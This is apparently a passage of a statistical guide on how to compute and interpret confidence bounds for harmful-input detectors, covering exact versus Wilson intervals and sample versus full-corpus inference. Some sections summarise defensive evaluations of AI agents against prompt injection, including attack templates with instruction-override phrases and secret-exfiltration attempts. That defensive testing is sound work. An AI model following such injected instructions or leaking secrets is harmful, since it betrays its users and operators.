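With no misses this comes to 2.03, so about 20,300 examples without a miss would be enough for a bound of 0.9999. A detector whose true rate is 0.9999 would pass that test 13 per cent of the time. The method has good average coverage because occasional large errors offset the region where the bound is never wrong, and a developer publishing a minimum may not want that trade-off.

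### The exact bound and its rivals

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound uses binomial probabilities directly. For a one-sided 95 per cent bound, the developer finds the miss rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of misses or fewer is 5 per cent. The chance that the resulting lower bound on the detection rate is too high never exceeds 5 per cent, whatever the true rate.

With no misses, a one-sided exact bound of 0.9999 requires 29,956 examples, which is 2,903 (about 11 per cent) more than the Wilson bound requires. The difference falls to about 6 per cent with one miss and 1.4 per cent with ten. In the running example of 10 misses in 100,000, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.999833 and the exact one is 0.999830.

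The order is reversed at the lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval. For a bound of 0.9999, the exact method requires 36,887 clean examples and the Wilson method requires 38,411. With ten misses in 100,000, the two lower ends differ by about 2 in 10 million. When misses are few, a developer who quotes this end can therefore use the Wilson formula without loss of safety.

The table compares five methods for clean results. Each percentage is the chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.9999 passes a test of the stated size without a miss.

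| Method | Clean examples, one-sided 95% bound | Chance of passing | Clean examples, lower end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | about 19,200 | 14.7% | about 25,100 | 8.1% |
| Mid-P | 23,025 | 10.0% | 29,956 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 27,053 | 6.7% | 38,411 | 2.1% |
| Exact | 29,956 | 5.0% | 36,887 | 2.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | about 32,700 | 3.8% | about 46,400 | 1.0% |

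The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution that favours rates near zero and one, updates it on the test result, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the updated distribution. Brown and colleagues recommend it alongside the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer because of its coverage over the whole range of proportions. They found that it fails at the extremes, so they use the exact limit when the count is zero. Software that omits this correction gives a far too favourable bound for a test with no misses.

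The mid-P method is a less strict version of the exact method that counts only half the probability of the observed result. When a test has no misses, no smaller count is possible, so halving that probability doubles the permitted error.

The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies Wilson's by adding misses and detections to the observed counts. It is wider than the Wilson interval and very cautious after a test with no misses, but its lower bound is not guaranteed to keep its stated confidence. By ten misses, the one-sided lower bound is slightly higher than the exact bound.

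### Approximate or guaranteed?

Statisticians disagree about what "95 per cent" should mean. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, give the traditional definition, under which coverage must be at least the nominal level at every value of the parameter. The exact interval meets that definition and the Wilson interval does not. But Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, argue that guaranteeing coverage can make intervals too wide.

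Brown and colleagues argue that the guarantee makes intervals wider than they need to be. Because counts are whole numbers, an interval whose coverage never falls below 95 per cent must usually have coverage above that, sometimes far above. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and think a 95 per cent interval should cover the truth approximately 95 per cent of the time. They add that most statistical models are themselves only approximately true, so a guarantee calculated from a model seldom carries over to real data.

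Several statisticians who commented on their paper disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage and too little as equally bad. They compared the choice to hiring a fortune teller, where one would prefer a track record that beat the advertised accuracy to one that fell short.

Corcoran and Mehta also showed that guaranteeing coverage need not make intervals much longer. They tested two less conservative methods whose coverage never falls below 95 per cent. With samples of 25, both gave shorter intervals on average than Wilson's for proportions above 0.9. Brown and colleagues replied that for other proportions these intervals could be 8 to 10 per cent longer than the approximate ones.

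Those shorter intervals do not help a developer who wants only a lower bound. Agresti and Min explain that one way to make exact intervals less conservative is to invert a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests that each allow half the error. A single test can have most of its 5 per cent error at one end, so the lower end of the resulting interval, quoted alone, has guaranteed confidence of only 95 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

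The case for the exact bound seems stronger for a published minimum detection rate. A bound that is too low undersells the detector, while one that is too high may lead someone to rely on the detector too much. The exact bound needs at most about 3,000 extra examples at this level, and a short line of code calculates it. Models are only approximate, which limits what the guarantee is worth. If many examples are near-copies of one another, the resulting error could easily be larger than the gap between 5 and 6.7 per cent. But that is no reason to add a second error that is so easy to avoid.

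### What the simulations covered

*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* calculates coverage and expected relative margin of error for four two-sided methods, at proportions from one in a million to one in ten. That range includes the miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The aim is to find the sample size beyond which each method stays within set tolerances.

For a proportion of 1 in 10,000, the strictest standard requires coverage between 94 and 96 per cent and a margin of error of no more than half the proportion. The Wilson interval needs about 290,000 examples to meet it, Agresti–Coull 470,000, Wald 740,000 and the exact interval a million. A looser standard allows coverage between 93 and 97 per cent and a margin of error of up to three quarters of the proportion. The Wilson interval needs about 75,000 examples to meet that standard, and the exact interval 160,000. With 100,000 examples,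 the Wilson interval would therefore meet the looser standard but not the strictest one.

The exact interval ranks last under the strict standard largely because the standard counts coverage above 96 per cent as a failure. That rule is reasonable for estimating a defect rate efficiently, but it is a poor way to choose a minimum for a safety claim, where extra coverage only lowers the published figure slightly. The standard also adds the errors at the two ends together, so it cannot show whether the lower end alone is reliable.

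The main simulation study in language-model evaluation is *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The researchers advise in its subtitle against using the central limit theorem, the usual justification for the Wald interval, with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 test results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), then measured the coverage of each kind of interval.

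With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent Wald interval had 92.5 per cent coverage. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to their nominal levels even in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and describe the exact interval as overly conservative.

Their design barely tests detection rates near 0.9999, since only 1 in 10,000 uniform draws would be that high. At 100 questions, Wilson coverage dips sharply for true accuracies between about 0.9982 and 0.9995, but a uniform draw lands there only about once in 800 tries, so the dip hardly changes the average coverage. The researchers also ran tests at fixed accuracies, but the highest was 0.95.

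Near one, the Bayesian method they recommend gives almost the same bound as the exact method they advise against. With a uniform prior, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound reaches 0.9999 after 29,955 examples without a miss, one fewer than the exact method requires.

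## What does the bound estimate when the examples are treated as a sample?

The coverage figures above assume that developers could repeat the test many times with new harmful examples. If they draw every example independently and at random from the same source, the Wilson lower bound is a lower confidence limit on the superpopulation rate, the chance that the detector catches a new example from that source.

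### One source, independent draws

The bound assumes that a single source gives each possible harmful example some probability of appearing, and that every test example is an independent draw from that source. If p is the probability that the detector misses a particular example, the miss rate q is the average of p over all possible examples, weighted by their probability of appearing. The bound applies to the detection rate, 1 − q.

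The rate depends on the source as well as the detector. If a developer switched to a source that produced the missed kinds of example twice as often, q would double with no change to the detector.

The binomial formula still holds when some requests are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1 in 5,000 of the source's requests is in a dialect that the detector handles badly, and that it misses half of those and catches everything else. Each draw then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a miss, independently of the others. The number of misses in 100,000 draws is therefore exactly binomial, with the same distribution as if every request were equally difficult.

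The variance shows the same thing. For a single draw,

q(1 − q) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right comes from randomness in the detector's answers, and the second from differences in difficulty between examples. A more uneven source has a larger second term and a smaller first term, but the total stays the same. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses this classical identity to separate two situations. If the examples are chosen at random, both terms count. If a repeat of the test would use the same examples, only the first does. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves the same half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50 per cent every time, although the binomial formula predicts variation.

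The mix of examples must therefore be random. A test of 100,000 random draws would contain about 20 requests in the dialect, sometimes 14 and sometimes 26, and the standard deviation of the miss count would be 3.2. If the developer instead included exactly 20 fresh dialect requests in every test, the standard deviation would be 2.2, and the Wilson interval would be wider than it needs to be.

### The idea in survey statistics

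Survey statisticians distinguish a population from the process that produced it. Graubard and Korn (2002) explain in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys* that survey methods historically focused on properties of finite populations, such as the average of some measurement over everyone living in a country. Scientists usually want to know about the superpopulation parameters, which are the parameters of the random mechanism that they assume generated those people's data.

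A sample can be two steps away from the superpopulation, because the finite population is itself a sample. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the uncertainty into two parts, one from seeing only part of the finite population and one from the finite population being a sample. For a simple random sample, the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of sampling directly from the superpopulation. Suppose a log of a million harmful requests is a random sample from some source, and a developer tests 100,000 requests picked at random from the log. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the variance of the miss count is 9 from testing only a tenth of the log and 1 from the log being a sample. The total is 10, as it would be if the developer had drawn the 100,000 directly from the source, and it doesn't depend on the size of the log.

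Standard survey formulas include a correction that narrows the interval when the sample takes up much of the population. Graubard and Korn show that leaving this correction out is not enough to make the interval valid for the superpopulation if the sample is stratified, meaning that the surveyor divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. The formula treats the size of each group as fixed, but a new population from the same mechanism would have groups of different sizes. If a developer stratified a corpus of 100,000 requests by dialect and tested nearly all of it, the formula without the correction would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 misses, when the right figure for the source is 3.2.

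Graubard and Korn also found that when surveyors pick groups first and then people within them, the standard formulas can "dramatically underestimate" superpopulation variability, even if the survey reaches only a small fraction of the people. For example, a developer might sample 1 per cent of the prompts from each of its five teams of testers. Because every team is in the sample, the formula has no term for differences between teams, even though five other teams might have written prompts that the detector misses more often.

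### Miller's framework for AI evaluations

Much current practice in AI evaluation follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic. Miller asks researchers to suppose that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population", so that they can measure the underlying skill instead of the score on those particular questions. Miller calculates intervals from a standard error, which for right-or-wrong answers gives the Wald interval. The same assumption justifies a Wilson interval equally well.

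Miller splits the variance of an average score into the same two parts as the identity above, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the model's answers. Adding questions reduces both parts, while asking each question K times divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

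If a detector misses ten of 100,000 examples and always gives the same answer to the same example, repeat runs add no information, because it would miss the same ten each time. At the other extreme is a detector whose every answer carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a random lapse, whatever the example. Ten runs of that detector on 100,000 examples would be as informative as one run on a million. A single run with ten misses cannot distinguish the two detectors, but a second run on the same examples would, because the detector with random lapses would almost certainly miss different ones.

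A developer who pools repeated runs without checking whether they miss the same examples can publish a bound that is too high. Ten runs on 100,000 examples might produce 100 misses in a million decisions, for a Wilson lower bound of 0.99988. If every run missed the same ten examples, the evidence is still ten misses in 100,000 and the bound is 0.99982. Miller warns against pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

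Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to make scores look more certain. In a true-or-false version of the example, temperature zero removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with a single run per question was already 1/4, so it doesn't fall, and the researcher can no longer reduce it by repeating runs.

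Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts of the variance on real models. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. About 80 per cent of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and by 23 per cent at most. A Wilson interval on the pooled runs was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to learn how large each part of the variance is, and that two or three runs are enough for that.

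### Samples from logged traffic

Treating the examples as a sample is easiest to defend when they were drawn at random from a real collection. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* to measure how common false content is, which is a different question from detection but uses the same statistics. They collected posts from six platforms in four European countries, drew a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, and had professional fact-checkers label them. They justify the Wilson interval by pointing out that another sample drawn under the same procedure, which they could actually repeat, would give a slightly different estimate.

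For Slovak posts, the estimate was 7.6 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 6.5 to 8.8 per cent. That interval covered only the uncertainty from the last step, sampling the collected posts for labelling. But only LinkedIn supplied random samples of its content, and the researchers found much of the rest through keyword searches. When they also allowed for the choice of keywords, the interval for Slovak widened to 4.5 to 16.7 per cent.

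The sampling rule also determines what the rate means. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave each post a chance of selection proportional to its views, so their figure is closer to a share of views than a share of posts. Similarly, a developer can sample harmful requests or the accounts that send them. An account that sent a thousand harmful requests would have a thousand chances of selection under the first rule and one under the second.

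Harmful inputs are usually too rare in logs for simple random sampling to be a practical way to measure detection rates near 99.99 per cent. Developers are likely to search with keywords or a classifier instead, and the examples then represent only the harmful inputs that the search can find. If the search tool resembles the detector, it will tend to overlook the same inputs that the detector misses, and the measured rate will be too high.

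### Examples from a seeded generator

A program that generates test examples at random can satisfy the assumption almost perfectly. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) tested a runtime, the software that carries out an AI agent's tool calls and messages. The runtime was Metere's own security-hardened version of an open-source project. A generator filled templates with random choices to produce four kinds of attack, along with legitimate messages. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed reproduces the same examples.

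In the largest run, the content checks caught all 10,000 attacks of each kind and raised no false alarms on 10,000 legitimate messages in each category. Metere reports a Wilson upper bound of 0.000384 on each false-alarm rate. The same formula gives a lower bound of 0.99962 on each detection rate.

These bounds hold for the generator's output. For attacks that arrive as text, the templates insert the patterns that the checks search for, such as phrases telling the model to ignore its instructions or strings that look like secret keys. So a miss would have meant that the software was broken. Metere calls the result "a coverage claim on the gate's own classifier surface, not a generalisation claim".

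Repeated examples do not spoil the bound. One kind of attack has about 58,000 distinct variants, and Metere expects repeats to begin at around 50,000 draws. If the variants are equally likely, the first repeat should in fact come after about 300 draws, and a run of 10,000 would contain about 9,200 different variants. But each draw is still independent of the ones before it, so the binomial model holds. (With so few variants, the developer could also run all of them and would need no interval.)

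To test generalisation, Metere had ten language models write attacks. An attack counted only if the checks blocked it or it matched a separate, broader list of patterns, and the checks blocked every attack that counted. Metere later added five patterns to the checks, which then blocked about 15 per cent more than before on new attacks that four of the models wrote to smuggle out secrets. The detection rate was 1.000 both times. The intervals around that rate therefore apply only to attacks that the checks or the list recognised, not to everything the models wrote.

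### Hand-collected benchmarks

People write or choose the examples in most safety benchmarks rather than drawing them at random. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, still defend part of the independence assumption. They argue that for any mix of questions a curator chooses, one can construct a distribution from which those questions would be independent draws. They do not extend this argument to wording, because the curator does not control how people might phrase a question and tends to write similar phrasings.

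Jo and Wilson compared models' scores on the original wording of a benchmark with their average scores across rewordings. They found a systematic difference in 38 of 56 experiments, with scores off by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. More questions in the same style would not have removed the difference. Testers' phrasing habits could bias a measured detection rate in the same way, and the Wilson interval would not reflect this bias.

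The argument about the mix of questions also has a weakness. If the source is defined as whatever distribution would make the curator's choices random, the assumption cannot be false, but readers learn little from it about what another example would look like. Zhou and colleagues chose their programming problems by a firmer rule, taking the 100 most recent ones available (they analysed 99). They still call the superpopulation reading "an idealisation", because they took every eligible problem from one period instead of a random selection.

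### What published papers say about their intervals

Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, points out that a result on a fixed set of cases is exact, so any interval around it must come from some other declared source of randomness, and a claim about future cases needs a stated population. Huang applies this to a leaderboard of 134 AI systems. Because nothing is known about how future entries would be chosen, the paper presents its intervals as a sensitivity analysis that treats the 134 systems as independent draws.

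*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states that its intervals assume its 225 short scenarios are a representative sample from a broader domain of relevant scenarios. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, although the boundaries of the domain are vague. *evalci* (2026), which documents a software library for such intervals, describes an evaluation result as a noisy estimate of "an underlying population quantity". The software calculates an interval from a table of per-item results however the items were chosen, so the user has to know whether they come from a larger population.

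Other papers are less clear. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard against attacks on language models with 320 harmful prompts for each attack method. They write that the Wilson interval "describes sampling uncertainty on that split", meaning the fixed set of test prompts. For one method, none of the 320 prompts got through, and the interval's upper limit was 1.2 per cent. The result on those 320 is known exactly, so the limit makes sense only for further prompts produced in the same way. The researchers seem to have this in mind when they warn that a printed 0.0 is not a guarantee. They also ran the guard with three random seeds and correctly did not pool the results, because the three runs judged the same prompts.

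Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, report no unsafe actions in 240 attack tests on AI agents that manage computer networks, with a Wilson upper limit of 1.58 per cent. They call this "a sample-level safety estimate" and say their statistics quantify uncertainty "in the evaluated sample". The rate in that sample is exactly zero, so the 1.58 per cent must refer to attacks outside it. The paper doesn't say what population those attacks would come from. Shayoni and colleagues built 80 attack scenarios by hand and ran each on three models. Their explanation of the result is more informative than the interval. The defence refuses any major change without a matching approval record, and none of the attacks had one. They limit their claim to cases where nobody has tampered with those records.

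*MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, names its target. Reviewers checked about 2,000 items, a quarter of the benchmark, and judged 94.4 per cent of them answerable. The paper gives an interval of 92.2 to 96.6 per cent for the "true corpus proportion". The unknown part is the other three quarters of the benchmark, and anyone could check those items too. (The margin of 2.2 points is a worst case for a sample of that size. At 94.4 per cent, the same formula gives about 1 point.)

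### Is the source a fiction?

One objection to this approach is that a hypothetical source does not exist, so nobody can inspect it or draw from it, and no observation could show that the bound is wrong. Miller seems to concede this by describing the superpopulation as hypothetical and unseen.

The interval estimates how different the result could have been if the testers had happened to write other prompts of the same kind. Knowing this helps a developer avoid claiming a fourth nine that another batch of prompts might not have supported. The source that the prompts are treated as a sample from does not have to exist for this purpose, since the calculation only shows how much the count could vary by luck.

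This reply is convincing when the interval is meant as a warning against reading too much into a score. It is weaker when a developer publishes the lower bound as a minimum, because users then rely on the claim that the rate for similar examples is no worse, and that claim depends heavily on what counts as similar. The lower bound is less than 0.0002 below 0.9999, so a small mismatch between the testers' prompts and the prompts readers imagine could easily change the rate by more than that.

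### Making the claim checkable

The objection is much weaker if the developer names the source and the sampling rule, and someone can draw a new sample. For a generator, this means publishing the program and choosing a new seed. Metere's program is public, and the run of 80,000 examples took about 15 minutes on one processor. For logged traffic, the developer would state the dates, which inputs were eligible, how they were sampled and who labelled the results.

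A hand-written benchmark needs more preparation. Testers could write 200,000 prompts under written instructions, and the developer could set aside a random half as the test set before building the detector. The test set would then be a random sample from the pool of 200,000. To check a broader claim about prompts written under those instructions, a second team would have to write a new batch under the same instructions.

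The fresh sample has to come after the developer stops adjusting the detector. Otherwise a good result may mainly reflect the adjustments, as it did for the automatic checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested.

In the running example, the published bound of 0.99982 corresponds to at most 18.4 expected misses per 100,000. A detector at that limit would miss 28 or more in a new sample of 100,000 about 2 per cent of the time. If a second sample of that size from the same source produced 28 misses, readers would have good reason to reject the bound.

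## Why is it not a confidence interval for a corpus that was tested in full?

In the running example, all 100,000 harmful examples were tested, so the detection rate on that corpus is known to be 0.9999. The Wilson lower bound of 0.99982 applies to the detection rate for the source of the examples, provided they were random draws from it. Developers sometimes misread the bound as a minimum for the rate on the corpus.

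### Nothing is left to estimate

If a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, and all 100,000 examples are correctly labelled as harmful, then testing every example is a census, so the measured detection rate is the corpus rate.

A confidence level refers to repeated tests. If the target is the source, each repeat would draw 100,000 new examples, and the number of misses would vary. But repeating the test on the full corpus means running the same detector on the same examples, and it would miss the same ten every time, so there is no sampling distribution for an interval to describe.

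Survey statisticians reach the same conclusion from their own definitions. *Sampling from Finite Populations*, by Montaquila and Kalton, sets out the design-based approach, in which each member of the population has a fixed value and chance enters only through the selection of members. There is only one way to select 100,000 examples from 100,000, so chance does not enter. *Finite Population Correction for Two-Level Hierarchical Linear Models* (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2018) notes that, under this approach, a national census has no sampling variability and its standard errors are zero. A researcher can still calculate a standard error from a census by assuming that the population was drawn from a superpopulation, but it measures uncertainty about the superpopulation.

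When a corpus is tested in full, the Wilson interval always contains the corpus rate, whatever the confidence level. The score test never rejects the observed rate, because that rate differs from the result by zero, and in a full test the observed rate is the corpus rate. With ten misses in 100,000 items, the 50 per cent interval runs from 8.1 to 12.4 misses per 100,000 and the 1 per cent interval from 9.96 to 10.04. Both contain the true figure of 10. The confidence level therefore does not tell readers how often the method fails, which is its purpose.

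### The correction for a finite corpus

The ordinary Wilson formula has no term for the size of the corpus. O'Neill derives a version that does, and its interval shrinks to the observed rate when the whole corpus is tested.

Suppose the developer tests n examples, picked at random from a corpus of N, and let Q be the miss rate in the whole corpus. The miss rate in the sample, x/n, varies around Q, but less than it would with draws from an unlimited source, because the sample makes up part of the corpus. Its variance is

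[Q(1 − Q)/n] × [(N − n)/(N − 1)]

The second factor is the finite-population correction. It is 1 for a sample of one and falls to 0 when n = N. With this variance, the condition for the ends of the Wilson interval becomes

(x/n − Q)² = z² Q(1 − Q)/n*, where n* = n(N − 1)/(N − n)

This is the ordinary condition with n* in place of n, so O'Neill's interval for the corpus rate is the Wilson interval for the same observed rate with an effective sample size of n*.

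The correction hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the corpus. If the developer's 100,000 examples came from a log of a million, n* would be about 111,000, and the lower bound for the log would be 0.999821 instead of 0.999816. But n* grows quickly as n approaches N. In a corpus of 100,000, a random sample of 90,000 is equivalent to about 900,000 independent examples, and one of 99,999 to about ten billion. At n = N the denominator is zero, n* is infinite and the interval shrinks to the observed rate, which is 0.9999 in the running example.

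Experiments on AI benchmarks agree closely with the correction. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model's score on a random subset of a benchmark predicts its score on the whole. Their formula for the sampling error contains the factor √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) for k items out of N, which is 1/√n* with k in place of n. When the subset grows from 2 to 50 per cent of the items, this factor shrinks sevenfold, compared with fivefold without the correction. The measured average error of random subsets fell 7.0-fold across 44 text benchmarks, from 7.37 to 1.05 percentage points. It also fell 7.0-fold across 16 multimodal benchmarks and 7.3-fold across ten benchmarks of AI agents.

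### The untested remainder

O'Neill derives another interval for the untested items. In his example, an inspector opens cans of food to check them. The shop cannot sell the opened cans, so only the quality of the unopened ones matters. A developer who adds every missed prompt to a blocklist could be in a similar position, because only untested prompts could still get past the detector.

For the untested remainder of the corpus, the effective sample size is n(N − n)/(N − 1). When n = N, this is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 1, while the interval for the whole corpus shrinks to a point. After a full test, the developer knows the corpus's detection rate, but no untested items are left, so the remainder has no detection rate and the data cannot rule out any value.

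The interval for the remainder starts to widen long before that. Each test gives the developer more information about the detector but leaves fewer untested examples, and the miss rate of a small set varies more than that of a large one. The effective sample size peaks at about N/4, when the developer has tested half the corpus. With 100,000 examples the peak is 25,000, so by this formula no partial test could give a lower bound above 0.99985 for the untested examples.

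### A corpus tested by half

Suppose the developer tests a random 50,000 of the 100,000 examples and the detector misses none. The ordinary Wilson bound is 0.99992, or at most 7.7 misses in the corpus. The correction raises n* to 99,999 and the bound to 0.99996, or at most 3.8 misses.

If the corpus contains M examples that the detector would miss, each has an even chance of being in the untested half, so the chance that all of them are there is about 1 in 2ᴹ. That is 3.1 per cent for five misses and 1.6 per cent for six. The lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval allows an error of 2.5 per cent, so the exact method can rule out six misses but not five, which gives a lower bound of 0.99995.

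For other sample sizes and counts, the probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) defines the general bound as the largest M for which the chance of finding no more misses than the test found is at least the permitted error. This table compares the three methods for a corpus of 100,000 when the test finds no misses, at the same 2.5 per cent error.

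| Examples tested | Limit on misses in corpus: ordinary Wilson | Corrected Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 90,000 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 99,000 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

When applied to the corpus, the ordinary formula allows for up to 3.8 misses among 100,000 examples (last row), even though the developer has tested them all and found none.

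The corrected formula is still approximate, because it adjusts the variance but keeps the normal approximation, and it errs by setting the limit on misses too low. If half the corpus is tested with no misses, the formula rules out four misses in the whole corpus. But a corpus with four misses would give that result 6.25 per cent of the time, two and a half times the permitted error.

O'Neill's formula for the remainder errs in the other direction. If the tested half has no misses, any misses in the corpus must be in the untested half, so the limit on the number of misses should be the same for the remainder and the corpus. But the remainder formula gives 7.7 and the corpus formula 3.8, because they calculate the variance at different miss rates. The corpus formula spreads the possible misses over 100,000 examples and the remainder formula over 50,000, which doubles the rate. O'Neill assumes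 that n and N − n are both large enough for the normal approximation, but near a detection rate of one, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of misses.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a rule for the number of examples to test. To rule out m or more misses in a corpus of N examples, with an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to test N(1 − δ^(1/m)) of them and find no miss. For a corpus of 100,000 and an error probability of 2.5 per cent, about 28,500 examples with no miss are enough to show that the corpus rate is at least 0.9999. The same claim about the source would take 36,887 by the exact method. Ruling out even a single miss in the corpus takes 97,500, because one missed example has a 2.5 per cent chance of being among the 2,500 left untested. Testing all 100,000 removes that remaining uncertainty about the corpus rate.

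Developers who want both ends of an exact interval can use the method in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021), which produces intervals with the smallest possible average size. As with other shortened two-sided intervals, the lower end is a poor choice for developers who publish only a minimum.

### When the labels are incomplete

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which examples are harmful. With logged traffic, a developer can run the detector on every message without labelling every message. The number of harmful messages the detector missed is then unknown, and so is the detection rate for the corpus.

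Suppose a log holds ten million messages, the detector marks 100,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 99,990 of those are harmful. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on the marked messages, however many there are, cannot give a useful limit on the misses. All 9.9 million unmarked messages could be harmful, and the reviewers would have seen the same labels.

Reviewers therefore have to sample the unmarked messages. If the detector missed at most ten harmful messages in the log, the corpus rate is at least 99,990/100,000, or 0.9999. By the planning rule, showing this with an error of 2.5 per cent requires a random sample of about 2.8 million unmarked messages, none of them harmful.

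A cleverer procedure could not avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid audit has a minimum size, even if the reviewers choose each message based on the previous labels. If the unmarked messages contain no harm and the developer wants a 90 per cent chance of establishing the rate, the audit must cover at least 787,500 unmarked messages on average. The same limits apply if the developer fixed the detector before the audit and the reviewers' labels are all correct, though correct labels are a strong assumption for millions of messages.

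The interval in this case describes real uncertainty about a fixed corpus, but that uncertainty comes from sampling the unmarked messages. The 100,000 in the denominator of the detection rate does not affect the interval's width.

### Merely conservative?

A developer could reply that the Wilson interval is at worst too wide, because the traditional definition sets only a minimum for coverage, and 100 per cent coverage meets it. The corpus rate is indeed at least 0.99982.

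If always containing the corpus's detection rate were enough to make the Wilson interval a confidence interval, the interval from 0 to 1 would be one too. Statisticians usually call a method conservative when it gives up some precision to protect against error about something unknown. The developer doesn't need that protection, because testing the whole corpus has already shown that the rate is 0.9999. The width of the Wilson interval reflects how much the count would vary if someone drew a new set of examples, and nobody is proposing to do so.

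Unnecessarily wide intervals can also hide real differences between detectors. Suppose a second detector misses 18 of the same 100,000 examples, eight more than the first. The first detector is certainly better on this corpus, but the Wilson intervals are 5.4 to 18.4 misses for the first and 11.4 to 28.5 for the second. Because they overlap, a reader might conclude that the test cannot show which is better. Sampling error does matter when estimating whether the first detector would also do better on new examples.

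Sancibrián (2024), in *Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations*, gives a practical example with data on 7,585 local US police agencies. Earlier researchers had predicted how many lethal encounters there would have been if the ten largest agencies had shared the characteristics of the Chicago police department. Their 90 per cent interval, which treated the agencies as a sample from a much larger population, was 545 to 700. When Sancibrián treated them as the whole population, the interval narrowed to 565 to 667. The narrower interval excluded the number that had actually occurred, while the wider one had left it possible that the change would make no difference. (Some width remained because yearly counts are an imperfect measure of an agency's underlying tendency to violence.)

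Lai and colleagues warn that researchers could arbitrarily redefine their population as a finite one to make their results look more certain. They advise researchers to decide before the analysis which population they want to generalise to, and to justify that choice. For the developer, the choice is between an exact 0.9999 that applies only to the corpus and a lower bound of 0.99982 that applies to the source.

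Published papers sometimes give a confidence interval for a corpus that was tested in full. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their automatic checks accepted none of 209 pieces of broken work, and they state an upper limit of 1.8 per cent "at 95% over this corpus". But the 209 are all the broken pieces in the corpus, so if the checks always give the same verdict, the false-accept rate over this corpus is exactly zero. The 1.8 per cent can only refer to other broken work. Even then, it is hard to say what wider population the 209 pieces represent, because 171 came from mechanical alterations and the other 38 were written to change the meaning.

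*ELISA* (2026), which presents an AI agent for analysing gene activity in single cells, has a similar difficulty. The agent recovered every item on two reference lists, one of 9 items and one of 20, with Wilson intervals of 0.70 to 1 and 0.84 to 1. The paper interprets these intervals as showing that a perfect score is still consistent with "a true rate somewhat below one". But the rate for the listed items in that test was 1, so a lower true rate could only apply to other items that might have been on such a list, or to further runs of the agent.

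*LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text written by language models, used a random seed to choose its 180 prompts from a larger pool, and another seed would have picked different prompts. For a perfect score, the Wilson interval for the score on the whole pool is 97.9 to 100 per cent. If the pool held 360 prompts, the finite-population correction would raise the lower end to 98.9 per cent.

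### Two distributions for the same data

After a full test of the corpus, the standard deviation of the miss count is 3.2 under the binomial distribution and zero under the hypergeometric. Both are correct, because the binomial applies when the corpus is treated as a sample from a larger population, and the hypergeometric applies when the corpus is the whole population.

Suppose a developer draws a corpus of 100,000 examples from a source with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, then tests a random half of it. Before the corpus is drawn, the number of misses in the tested half follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. Once the corpus is drawn and contains, say, ten examples that the detector would miss, the number in the tested half follows a hypergeometric distribution, also with a mean of 5. The hypergeometric distribution is conditional on the corpus, and averaging it over all the corpora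 that the source might have produced gives the unconditional binomial distribution.

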